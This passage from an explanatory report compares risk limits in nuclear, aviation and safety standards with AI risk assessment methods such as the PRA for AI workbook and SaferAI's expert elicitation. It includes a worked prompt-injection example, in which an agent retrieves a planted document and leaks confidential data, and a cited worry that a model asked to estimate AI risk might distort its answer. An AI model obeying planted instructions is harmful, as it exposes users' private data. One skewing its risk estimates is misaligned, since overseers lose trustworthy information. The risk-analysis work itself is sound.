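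Defence in depth limits how far an operator can rely on a good PRA result. The NRC uses it partly to guard against failures that nobody has foreseen, which the calculated frequency therefore leaves out. The NRC asks for a reasonable balance between preventing accidents, containing releases and protecting the public, so a very low CDF does not make up for a weak containment. It also discourages operators from relying too heavily on procedures and training where equipment could do the job. Monitoring is needed because the failure rates in the PRA can become incorrect. If less frequent testing lets the same fault develop in many valves, the operator needs to find out before it causes an accident.

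The boundaries in the table are deliberately approximate. An operator slightly over a line can argue that the PRA overstates the risk or leaves out a benefit, and the NRC examines proposals more closely as they approach a line. Operators who approve their own changes without NRC review don't have this flexibility. If the calculated risk exceeds the guideline, they must treat the guideline as not met, and can then take the case to the NRC. AI developers who approve their own deployments are in a similar position, but many have no equivalent regulator to appeal to.

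The NRC acknowledges that it could have allowed any increase in risk that still left the public adequately protected. It chose a stricter policy because PRA results are uncertain and new safety issues keep emerging even in a mature industry.

### Aircraft, British industry and safety functions

American and European regulators of large aircraft require any catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable", which their guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight-hour. To set this figure, they started from the accident record, in which serious accidents had happened about once in a million flight-hours and about a tenth of them came from failures of aircraft systems. That gives about one accident from system failures in 10 million flight-hours. Regulators assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided this rate equally among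 them to get one in a billion for each. Here too, meeting the frequency limit isn't enough, because regulators also forbid any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses two limits for the yearly risk of death. A risk above one in 1,000 for a worker, or one in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally unacceptable. A risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, a company must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means adopting each safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The NRC's 1982 draft goals contained a similar duty to keep society's risk "as low as reasonably achievable", but the agency dropped it a year later. The British regulator also regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable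 if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, assigns each safety function, such as an automatic shutdown, to one of four safety integrity levels. For a function that operates only rarely, level 1 allows a probability of failure on demand between 0.01 and 0.1, and each higher level is ten times stricter, down to between 0.00001 and 0.0001 at level 4. If a dangerous event would happen once in ten years without protection, and the company can tolerate it once in 5,000 years, the function may fail at most once in 500 demands, which requires level 2. Users of the standard choose the tolerable frequency. For software, the standard relies largely on prescribed development methods, because a programming error is not a random breakdown with a known rate.

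| Source of the limit | Harm | People at risk | Unit | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC health objectives | Death of one person | Neighbours within 1 or 10 miles | Year, for each plant | Other accidents and cancers |
| Aircraft rules | Loss of the aircraft | Mainly those on board | Flight-hour | Past accident record |
| British individual limits | Death of one person | A worker or neighbour | Year | Risks people already accept |
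| IEC 61508 | Defined by the user | Defined by the user | Hour or demand | Tolerable risk set elsewhere |

### Can AI borrow these limits?

Some uses of AI have all the elements listed in the table. If a system advises patients on medicine doses, the harm is a dosing error, the people at risk are the patients, the unit is a consultation, and the comparison is the error rate of doctors and pharmacists. A regulator could require the system to match that rate or improve on it by some factor. IEC 61508 would then help divide the requirement among safeguards, although its software development methods are designed for programs whose rules engineers write themselves.

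Setting a limit for a catastrophe that could reach anyone is much harder. The reactor figure of one in 10,000 per year limits damage to fuel, so it should not be taken as society's limit for disasters. Even the worst core damage accident in the NRC's calculation gives a person nearby only a 0.4% chance of fatal cancer. If an AI catastrophe were certain to kill everyone, the objective for prompt death would allow it only once in 2 million years.

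For smaller catastrophes, the same objective is very lenient. Suppose an AI system might cause an accident that kills a million people at random out of a world population of 8 billion. Each person's chance of being among them is one in 8,000, so one such accident every 250 years would keep everyone's yearly risk at one in 2 million. The British criterion for large accidents is 400,000 times stricter if it is extended in proportion, so that an accident with twice as many deaths must be half as frequent. A million deaths would then be intolerable more than once in 100 million years. The NRC's rule limits only each individual's risk, which works for a reactor because few people live within a mile of it. With the whole world at risk, a regulator would also have to decide how much worse it is for a million people to die together than separately, which the 1986 objectives do not address.

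The number of systems also matters. A limit for each reactor protects its neighbours because most people live near one plant at most, but widely used AI systems may all put the same people at risk. If 100 systems each added the permitted 0.1% to everyone's risk of accidental death, together they would add 10%. A regulator would need to set a total limit and divide it among the systems, much as the aircraft regulators divided theirs among 100 failures.

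Applying the aircraft figure to AI requires choosing a unit. If people used a chatbot for 100 million hours a day, one catastrophe per billion hours of use would mean one every ten days. A yearly limit avoids this problem, but it becomes harder to meet as more people use the system.

AI regulators also lack a background rate. The NRC could look up how many Americans die in accidents or of cancer, but nobody knows the rate of biological attacks that kill 100,000 people, so a regulator could not calculate 0.1% of it. There is no nuclear precedent for this kind of scenario either. The NRC excluded sabotage and the theft of nuclear material from its 1983 goals because it had no basis for measuring those risks.

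## Searching for the hazards of a general-purpose AI system

Comparing an AI system's risk with a limit requires first finding the hazards that contribute to that risk. Reactor analysts search records for initiating events, but the developer of a new general-purpose AI system has few comparable records. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a nonprofit project, is the most developed attempt to adapt PRA to this situation.

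The assessor receives a spreadsheet called the workbook. It contains a list of characteristics that an AI system might have, example scenarios, scales for severity and likelihood, and a log for written reasoning. The assessor picks one of 11 levels of depth and records the system's version, its safeguards, their access to the model, and the period the assessment covers, such as one year. For each characteristic, they write scenarios that end in harm and rate how severe and how likely each one is. The workbook converts these ratings into risk levels from 0 to 9. It produces a report card, a table counting the scenarios at each severity and likelihood, and a permanent copy of the log.

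### Going through the system aspect by aspect

Wisakanto and colleagues call the characteristics "aspects" and sort them into four categories:

| Category | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the system can do | Reasoning, autonomy, use of software tools |
| Domain knowledge | Expertise that could enable harm | Software engineering, life sciences |
| Affordances | What its surroundings allow it to do | Access to tools, speed and scale |
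| Impact domains | Who or what it could harm | Individuals, society, the biosphere |

The categories contain ten groups and 61 aspects. For each aspect, the assessor imagines that it reaches the highest level plausible for this system while everything else stays the same, and asks what harm becomes possible. For tool access, for example, the assessor asks what the existing model could do if its operator connected it to every tool it might plausibly get. The assessor can ask this even if no accident has happened yet.

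The assessor also considers harm from both the system's competence and its incompetence. In the workbook's examples for reasoning, a competent system combines knowledge from several fields to devise a new scam that steals about $20 million, and an incompetent one misunderstands cause and effect while helping to manage a financial market or a nuclear plant. The authors expect competence to cause the larger harms. Harm from competence is also harder to test for, because a tester can check whether a system does its job but can't easily list everything it might do too well.

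Some hazards arise only when several aspects combine. A model that reasons well, knows a lot about cybersecurity and has privileged access to a network could plan attacks that would be impossible without all three. But 61 aspects form 1,830 pairs and 35,990 sets of three, so nobody can check every combination. The deeper levels of assessment cover pairs, and for larger combinations the authors recommend using catalogues of known threats. They consider a full list of hazards impossible, so they present the search as a way of sampling them.

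### One hazard from aspect to report card

One of the paper's examples is an AI agent that answers questions using a store of documents and can itself add documents to the store. This aspect, "autonomous data management", is in the "agency" group. An attacker writes a document containing instructions for the agent, which adds it to the store. Later, the agent retrieves the document while handling a routine question, follows the instructions and sends confidential data to the attacker. The harm is a loss of individual privacy.

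The assessor can trace this pathway forward from the aspect, as in an event tree. *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, a page on the PRA for AI website, suggests several initiating events for such a tree, including an attacker bypassing the model's safeguards, fine-tuning that changes its behaviour, and a sudden jump in capabilities. The assessor can also work backward from the leaked data, as in a fault tree. This might reveal another route to the same harm, such as the agent emailing a confidential file to the wrong person.

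The authors don't put numbers on this hazard, so the following ones are invented. The assessment covers one year. The assessor gives a 20% chance that an attacker gets such a document into the store. If that happens, there is a 30% chance that the agent retrieves it, and if the agent retrieves it, a 30% chance that it follows the instructions. The last figure could come from red teaming, in which testers attack the system on purpose. Wisakanto and colleagues would treat such a test result as partial evidence, to be weighed against how closely the test resembled real use. The chance of a leak is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.018, or 1.8%. The assessor expects the leak to cost $300 million and looks this up on the severity scale:

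| Severity | Name | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million |
| 2 | Tragic | 20 | $200 million |
| 3 | Severe | 700 | $7 billion |
| 4 | Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion |
| 5 | Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion |
| 6 | Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion |

The death counts come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers and rounding: 21, then 21 × 34 = 714, then 714 × 55 = 39,270, and so on. The steps grow larger to reflect the view that AI harms can cascade through society, but this particular sequence was chosen for convenience. The $40 billion at severity 4 is probably a misprint for $400 billion, since the levels on either side work out to about $10 million per death.

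A $300 million leak has severity 2. The workbook then finds the risk level from this table, in which the columns are the six severities:

| Chance within the period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
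| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Below 1 in 1 trillion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A 1.8% chance at severity 2 gives risk level 5. The assessor can add a worse version of the same leak, such as one with a 1 in 5,000 chance of costing $10 billion, which gives level 4. They log their assumptions, the quality of the evidence and how much the ratings would change if an assumption were wrong. The report card shows the highest risk level for the whole system and for each group, so it shows 5 for agency unless another scenario in that group scores higher.

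### What the bands can support

Wisakanto and colleagues use bands because a neural network has no parts with recorded failure rates, and its behaviour can change with fine-tuning or a new release. They think it is more honest to give a band that covers a factor of ten than an exact probability for something that has never happened.

A factor of ten is narrow by the standards of PRA, though. The Space Shuttle analysts gave a burst disk an error factor of 15, which makes the 95th percentile 225 times the 5th, a range more than two bands wide. An assessor who puts a new AI hazard in a single band is therefore claiming more certainty about it than those analysts claimed about the burst disk. The paper leaves formal error bars to future research.

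The likelihood scale also has flaws that could mislead assessors. It has no band for chances between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion. It gives familiar events as examples for each band, but some are in the wrong band. It lists seven heads in a row under 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, although the chance is 1 in 128. It lists three double sixes in a row under 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, but the chance is 1 in 46,656, which is two bands lower.

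Even with a corrected scale, combining bands quickly loses precision. If an assessor puts each of three steps in the band from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, the probability of all three is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000, a range of three bands. The risk levels are only a ranking, so adding or averaging them makes no sense. A 10% chance of 700 deaths and a 1 in 100,000 chance of 500 million deaths are both level 7, but the expected deaths are 70 and 5,000.

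The report card shows the highest level so that many minor scenarios don't dilute a serious one, but this ignores how many serious scenarios there are. Suppose an assessor finds 100 separate scenarios that would each kill at least 3.5 million people, and each has a chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Each gets level 6, so the report card shows 6. Together, they have an expected frequency between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 for the period, which would be level 8.

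The workbook counts the scenarios at each severity and likelihood, 100 in total, but adding them up doesn't give a reliable top-level risk frequency either. The authors deliberately allow aspects to overlap, so the same pathway may appear twice, and hazards that the assessor didn't sample are missing. They also warn that a single figure for the whole system hides important differences between risks.

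When a team assesses a system, the final rating is the highest that remains after the assessors compare their reasoning. Taking the maximum also means that more searching can raise a system's rating but never lower it, so a developer who searches carelessly may get a better report card than one who searches well. If a regulator used the report card to decide on deployment, it would have to specify how thorough the search must be.

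The bands are more useful for comparing hazards whose likelihoods are far apart. If two hazards have the same severity and their likelihoods are three bands apart, one is at least 100 times as likely as the other. Their order stays the same even if the assessor rated the more likely one a band too high and the other a band too low. A company can use this ranking to decide which hazard to work on first.

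### Two other ways to find hazards

An analyst who draws a fault tree has to choose the undesired outcome first. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst instead lists the ways each part of a system can fail and works out the effects. In the earlier example of an AI agent with a filter and a human reviewer, the fault tree covered only harmful actions that the agent completes. An analyst using FMEA would also ask what happens if the filter wrongly blocks the agent halfway through a task, which might leave a hospital's records half updated. For the alert system, the analyst would consider too many alerts as well as too few, and might realise that false alarms lead the reviewer to ignore real ones. Because FMEA usually examines one failure at a time, it is worse than a fault tree at finding dangerous combinations of failures.

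System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from control instead of failure. The analyst maps which people and machines control which processes, then asks how each command could lead to harm. For the reviewer's command to approve an action, the possibilities include:

| How the command becomes unsafe | Example |
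|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it when needed | The reviewer doesn't approve an urgent repair to a failing server |
| The controller gives it when it causes harm | The reviewer approves a payment because the agent's summary omits who receives it |
| The controller gives it at the wrong time | The reviewer approves a deletion after the only backup has expired |
| The command lasts too long | The agent reuses one approval for later actions |

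In the last example, the agent, the filter and the reviewer may all work as their designers specified. A fault tree built from component failures would omit this hazard unless the analyst had already thought of it. STPA needs no failure rates, which is an advantage for a learned system. But it doesn't produce a frequency either, so anyone comparing the hazard with a frequency limit still has to estimate how often it would occur.

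### Whether the framework works in practice

Nobody seems to have published an assessment that applies the framework to a real AI model. Wisakanto and colleagues planned to publish case studies, but in August 2025 the project's website, PRA for AI, still listed a detailed case study as upcoming. The workbook was then an alpha version from November 2024.

There also seems to be no published test of whether different assessors agree. The PRA for AI team revised the procedure after specialists from high-risk industries commented on its clarity and the consistency of its estimates, but the team doesn't report a trial in which several people rated the same system. The project's *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk* acknowledges that estimates may be inconsistent and that the examples might anchor assessors' thinking. The team also compared PRA with other ways of assessing AI,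 such as benchmarks and audits, and rated it high on seven of nine criteria, including how much of the threat to society it covers, but low on objectivity.

The high rating for coverage is only a prediction until someone tries the framework on a real model. A useful trial would give several teams the same model and compare the hazards they find as well as the bands they choose. Close agreement on the bands would offer little reassurance if each team had missed a severe hazard that another team found.

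### The objection to borrowed methods

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that AI researchers have borrowed safety engineers' methods even though the conditions that made them valid don't hold for AI. Engineers developed fault trees and FMEA for hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates. Software failures are systematic. If a program fails because two processes change the same variable at once, the fault will remain until someone changes the design. Khlaaf therefore considers both methods unsuitable for AI and recommends building on standards that examine the whole system, such as the US military's MIL-STD-882E.

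She makes a similar complaint about the word "safety". Some AI researchers call a system safe when it follows human intentions, but safety engineers ask whether it harms others, which it may do by working as its designers intended. A developer who confuses the two meanings may use the language of safety engineering without having assessed those harms.

Touzet and colleagues, however, argue that developers can adapt fault trees, FMEA and STPA to AI. Wisakanto and colleagues concede that calculations based on the average time between component failures are not enough for AI. Their search doesn't depend on such data, and it includes harm from competence, so it also covers systems that do what their designers wanted. Khlaaf's objection is therefore stronger against multiplying failure rates than against using the diagrams to look for hazards.

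Systematic failures can still have a frequency. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice whenever it receives a certain kind of question, and one question in 10 million is of that kind. If the model receives 100 million questions a day, it will give dangerous advice about ten times a day. But this rate depends on the users as much as on the model. An attacker who discovers which questions trigger the failure can cause it as often as they like.

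An estimate of this kind therefore needs a known operational profile. Khlaaf argues that nobody can feasibly assess the risk of a general-purpose model without defined operating conditions, because it has too many possible uses. She proposes adopting the "operational design domain" from automated driving, a description of the conditions in which a system should work properly. A hospital could write one for an assistant that only checks medicine doses. Wisakanto and colleagues also require assessors to record the intended uses, but they let one assessment cover an entire product line, including future versions. The assessor then has to estimate how often a model that doesn't exist yet will cause harm in uses nobody has tried.

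## Estimating probabilities from expert judgment

Analysts who have no record of how often something happens can ask specialists to estimate it. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for collecting such estimates, and nuclear analysts rely on it too. SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the paper by Touzet and colleagues, has used it to estimate how much AI adds to the damage from cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack.

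The method has six steps. The team chooses scenarios, splits each into factors, estimates what those factors would be without AI, and picks benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks for AI models). It then asks experts how each factor would change as benchmark scores rise, and combines their answers.

### Splitting an attack into factors

Each scenario combines an attacker, a target and a method. Murray and colleagues count 560 possible combinations in their examples. SaferAI kept nine, preferring attacks that are common, realistic and likely to benefit from AI. The nine range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Several involve ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment.

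The team then splits each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 150 |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 75 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $750,000 |
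| Expected damage per year | $50 million | $253 million |

Each factor rises by only 50%, but expected damage rises fivefold because the factors multiply. The top-level risk frequency in this example is the number of successful attacks per year, which rises from 100 to about 340. SaferAI also reports expected damage in dollars.

AI may attract new criminals or let existing ones attack more often, and estimating the number of attackers separately from the number of attempts per attacker can distinguish these effects. As in an event tree, the chance of success is the product of conditional probabilities, one for each stage of the attack, such as getting into a network, spreading through it and locking the files.

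The team estimated the baseline without AI from police reports, security company data and past cases, mostly from the two or three years before criminals widely adopted AI. These data are poor because attackers publish little about their failures and victims often hide attacks to protect their reputation. One cybersecurity expert therefore reviewed each baseline and could correct the numbers.

A reviewer who receives a finished model may accept it without checking it carefully. To test this, the team falsified three of the 12 probabilities it sent to one reviewer, along with the reasoning behind those three. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and noticing a planted error is easier than confirming that the other nine probabilities are right.

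### From benchmark scores to attacks

SaferAI needed benchmarks that the best models had not yet mastered and whose tasks could be ranked by difficulty. It chose Cybench and BountyBench from about two dozen candidates. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that a model must find, exploit or fix.

The experts estimated how likely a criminal group would be to complete a given stage of the attack if it had unrestricted access to an AI model that can reliably solve a certain task and all easier ones, but usually fails at harder ones. They could consider what else such a model would probably be able to do.

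Experts have to extrapolate a long way from the benchmark scores. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests whether a model can deceive people, although several of the attacks begin with a deceptive email. To estimate the number of attackers, an expert has to judge from a model's skill at hacking puzzles how many more people will take up cybercrime. Murray and colleagues found that estimates rose more steeply with BountyBench scores than with Cybench scores. This may be because BountyBench is more relevant to real attacks, or just because the tasks they selected from it covered a wider range of difficulty.

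Human experts estimated only one of the nine scenarios in full, a ransomware attack on a small business. The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The scenario had ten factors and the team used five tasks per benchmark, so each expert answered 50 questions. To save time, the team didn't ask about stages at which attackers already succeed at least 85% of the time. For each question, the experts gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. They then discussed their answers in an online workshop led by superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, and answered the questions again individually.

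### Combining the answers

The team turns each expert's answer into a probability distribution and combines the distributions by Monte Carlo sampling. In each run, the computer picks one expert at random and draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions.

Keeping each expert's answers together matters when experts disagree about every factor. Suppose one expert thinks AI will double all four factors and another thinks it will change none of them. The first expects 16 times the damage and the second expects no change, so the average is 8.5 times. If the computer picked an expert separately for each factor, the average would be about 5 times (1.5 to the fourth power), and most runs would mix the two experts' answers into a combination that neither believes.

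For quantities such as the number of attackers, SaferAI uses a distribution with a lower end a, a most likely value m and an upper end b. Its mean is (a + 4m + b)/6. If an expert thinks 100 attackers is most likely but the number could be anywhere from 50 to 600, the mean is 175. The ends of an expert's range therefore affect the expected damage even if their best guess stays the same.

### Estimated damage at three levels of AI

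Murray and colleagues compare the baseline with two levels of AI. The first is the best AI of October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench and OpenAI's Codex with the o3 model solved 12.5% of BountyBench. The second is a hypothetical AI that can solve even the hardest tasks in both benchmarks.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected damage was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI, and across the scenarios it rose again with AI that had mastered the benchmarks. At the 2025 level, damage from phishing by amateurs increased the most. The main cause of the increase varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. The team also paired small and large targets to see whether AI would help attackers take on bigger victims, and the results were mixed. In the estimates, AI led more criminals to attack small businesses with ransomware, but hardly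 more to attack large ones.

In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the expected damage fell when attackers gained access to the AI of 2025. This is hard to believe, since attackers can stop using AI if it slows them down. The estimates for these scenarios came from language models, and their ranges were often much narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline. For example, if the baseline for the number of attackers runs from 50 to 600 with a most likely value of 100, and the estimate with AI runs from 80 to 120 with the same most likely value, the mean falls from 175 to 100, a 43% drop that nobody predicted. The language models' output also included arguments that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, so the fall in expected damage is not entirely an artefact of the narrower ranges.

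The spread of possible damage also widened with capability in almost every scenario. Some of this comes from scale, because multiplying every estimate by ten makes the dollar range ten times as wide. But when the team rescaled the distributions from the nine human experts to remove this effect, the extreme values still became more prominent at each level. The experts had seen what current AI can do for criminals, but they had to guess what an AI that masters both benchmarks could do. They also disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, perhaps because a probability can't exceed 1 but the number of attackers has no obvious maximum.

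At both levels of AI, the mean of the human experts' distribution was above its 75th percentile. A few very high estimates can cause this. If eight experts expect the damage to double and a ninth expects it to increase a hundredfold, the mean is about 13 times the baseline. None of the experts predicted that value, and a company that reported it would mainly be reporting the ninth expert's opinion.

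Murray and colleagues say the exact figures should not yet guide decisions. Most come from an experimental method that uses language models to produce estimates, and nobody has checked the figures against real attacks. The risk models also assume that defenders don't respond to AI and that attackers get around all of a developer's safeguards.

The last assumption is a particular problem for a deployment decision, because adding a good safeguard would not change the estimated damage unless the team also estimated how many attackers the safeguard stops. The estimates also use a world without AI as the baseline, but a developer needs to know how much a new model would add to what criminals can already do with existing ones. If an equally capable model is freely available, the estimated increase in damage over the baseline could be large even though this deployment adds very little.

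### How far to trust the experts

An expert is well calibrated if their probabilities match how often they turn out to be right. For example, about 80% of the ranges they give with 80% confidence should contain the true value. Nobody can check this for the nine experts, because the true values are unknown.

Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guess was far from the group's average. An expert who disagrees with eight equally well-informed colleagues has a reason to be less certain. The correlation between the width of an expert's range and the distance from the average varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts were almost as confident when they disagreed with the group as when they agreed with it. This is a weaker test than checking calibration, because the whole group could be wrong even if the correlation were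 perfect.

Some answers suggest that the task was too demanding. One expert's estimate for the case with AI was only a third of the baseline, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for all five capability levels. Experts also had to combine several events in their heads when an attacker repeats a stage, such as moving from one computer to the next.

Researchers can test these estimates. Murray and colleagues want to publish predictions before uplift studies, which compare people's performance on a task with and without AI. One of SaferAI's models predicts many more attacks per ransomware group once AI masters BountyBench, and security companies should be able to detect the increase. If an increase of that size doesn't appear, the estimates or the model behind them need revision. But an increase might not be due to AI, because criminals and defenders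 change their methods for many other reasons.

### Language models as estimators

Nine scenarios, each with several factors, require thousands of estimates, far more than a small group of experts can supply. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. Each simulated expert analysed the benchmark task, made an estimate and then checked it for overconfidence. A human expert reviewed the results for implausible values.

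The team also ran this procedure on the small-business scenario to compare the language model with the human experts. The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so if its estimates of attackers, attempts and damage were all 70% lower, the expected damage would be 37 times lower. The estimates of the increase in damage actually differed more than tenfold in places.

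Murray and colleagues think their estimates from language models could be too low, but the human estimates could instead be too high. Comparing the two doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

The language model also made different mistakes from the human experts. It sometimes predicted less damage from an AI that could solve a harder task, although the instructions said this AI could also solve all the easier ones. Its five personas agreed with each other more than the human experts did, possibly because they are all the same model. Its uncertainty also didn't grow steadily with capability, unlike the humans'. A decision maker who looked only at its estimates would think that experts are about as sure about future AI as about today's.

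SaferAI's other tests were more favourable. Murray and colleagues report that the estimator distinguished hard benchmark tasks from easy ones, and that its estimates changed sensibly when they described a stronger attacker or a better defence. The estimates also stayed within 3.6 percentage points when they switched between two benchmarks that measure the same ability. These tests check consistency, and consistent estimates can still be wrong by a factor of ten.

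Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, discuss the same question after a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modeling and governance. They cite Selby and colleagues, who found that language models give biased estimates on less familiar subjects and that estimates differ between models. They also consider the approach circular, since a developer would be asking a language model how dangerous language models are. A more capable model might recognise the purpose of the question and distort its answer. Even if language models became as accurate as people, policymakers might not accept their estimates.

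### A network built around a threshold

Krystal Jackson, first author of the workshop paper, had earlier proposed another approach with different colleagues. SaferAI follows an attack from beginning to end and estimates the damage, whereas Jackson's team starts from a risk threshold and estimates how likely an AI-enabled threat is to cross it. Crossing the threshold would trigger a response such as an audit or a pause in deployment.

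Both teams use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which variables influence which others. Each variable has a table of probabilities that depends on the variables pointing to it. Suppose a regulator's threshold is $1 billion of damage from AI-enabled attacks in a year, and the network contains only an AI model's ability to find serious software flaws and the speed at which defenders fix them. These are invented chances of crossing the threshold:

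| | Defenders fix flaws quickly | Defenders fix flaws slowly |
|---|---|---|
| The AI can find serious flaws | 5% | 20% |
| The AI can't find them | 1% | 2% |

If the AI has a 30% chance of having the ability and defenders have a 50% chance of responding quickly, the chance of crossing the threshold is 4.8%. The developer then runs a test that 90% of capable models and 20% of incapable ones pass. The AI passes, which raises the probability that it has the ability from 30% to 66% and the chance of crossing the threshold from 4.8% to 8.7%. If the regulator allows at most 5%, the developer can't deploy. But if software companies could guarantee quick fixes, the chance would fall to 3.6% and deployment would be acceptable again.

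SaferAI's published models hold defences constant, so they could not show the effect of quicker fixes. But a network like this one doesn't show which stage of an attack AI makes easier. Its tables also grow quickly. A variable that depends on ten yes-or-no variables needs a table with 1,024 rows, and experts have to fill in most of them because there is so little data. Because the arrows can't form a loop, the network also can't directly represent defenders responding to attacks and attackers responding to the new defences.

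| | SaferAI | Jackson's team |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A specific attack | A risk threshold |
| Result | Expected damage per year | Probability of crossing the threshold |
| Defences | Fixed | Variables in the network |
| Best suited to | Finding the stages where AI helps attackers most | Deciding whether to require an audit or a pause |

Jackson and colleagues don't choose between the two approaches. The workshop participants largely agreed that different decisions need different models, and that several imperfect models are better than one. If two models disagree about the amount of damage but both rank safeguard A above safeguard B, a developer can be more confident about choosing A. The participants also thought that models covering only some scenarios give lower bounds on the total risk, which makes them less suited to checking a threshold. Jackson and colleagues include people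 from both teams, so the methods' own designers took part in the comparison.

### Asking for the total directly

Both approaches assume that experts estimate more accurately when they answer several small questions rather than one big one. Some critics doubt this and would instead show experts the AI system, describe everything it can do, and ask how much damage it will cause in a typical year. Experts would still explain their reasoning, perhaps with a rough calculation, but the final number would be their overall judgment.

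The critics mainly argue that a fixed formula leaves out considerations that could change the answer completely. If AI makes ransomware more profitable, more criminals will take it up. If losses grow, companies will spend more on security and governments may intervene. Defenders can use the same AI to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. Any of these could matter more than an exact estimate for one stage of an attack. SaferAI's formula treats its main factors as independent, so the number of attackers doesn't respond to their chance of success. An expert who estimates the total directly can allow for all of these effects.

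Defenders of decomposition reply that experts can't easily consider all of this at once and may be imagining different attacks when they answer a broad question. If one expert expects $100 million of damage and another expects $10 billion, nobody knows whether they disagree about AI or interpreted the question differently. If they estimate each factor separately, they may find that they disagree only about the number of attackers. The company can then look for evidence on that point. It can also see which stage of the attack AI makes easier, which a single total would not reveal.

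Experts may understand even a narrow question differently. Murray and colleagues concede that experts estimating a small step may imagine different methods of attack, and that the combined result may then describe no realistic attack. Experts asked whether a state's hackers will get into a network can draw on what they know about how often this happens, whereas a list of specific ways in will always miss some. The workshop participants also worried that more detail can make a model look more accurate than its data allow.

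Agreement on the factors can also be misleading. Suppose all the experts accept the numbers in the ransomware example, which imply $253 million of damage a year, but most of them expect only $100 million because they think companies will improve their defences. They then disagree with the formula, which SaferAI chose, and the team won't find out unless it asks them for a total.

The obvious solution is to ask experts for both a direct estimate of the total risk and estimates of the components used to calculate it. A large gap between the two totals would show that the formula omits something the experts consider important, or that they haven't thought through what their own estimates imply. No published study seems to have tried this for AI-enabled cyberattacks. Until one does, there is much better reason to think that decomposition helps a company decide which part of the risk to work on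 than that it makes the total more accurate. A company that deploys whenever the total is below a limit depends on the total being accurate.

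## Estimating probabilities from tests and operating records

A company can replace some expert judgment with data by counting failures in tests or in real use. For the AI agent in the earlier example, it could send the automatic filter several thousand harmful actions and record how many get through. But the most serious failures are usually too rare to appear in a test, so the company needs to know what it can conclude from seeing none.

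### What a clean test record shows

If a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that would make such a clean record only 5% likely, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Any higher value of p would make a clean record even less likely. For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n.

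| Upper bound on the failure probability | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion per hour | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two failures raise it to 6.3/n.

To pass a test like this reliably, a system needs a failure probability far below the limit. A system that only just meets a limit of 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a failure. A system with a failure probability ten times lower still has a 26% chance of failing at least once. To have a 95% chance of passing, a system needs a true failure probability of about 1 in 580,000.

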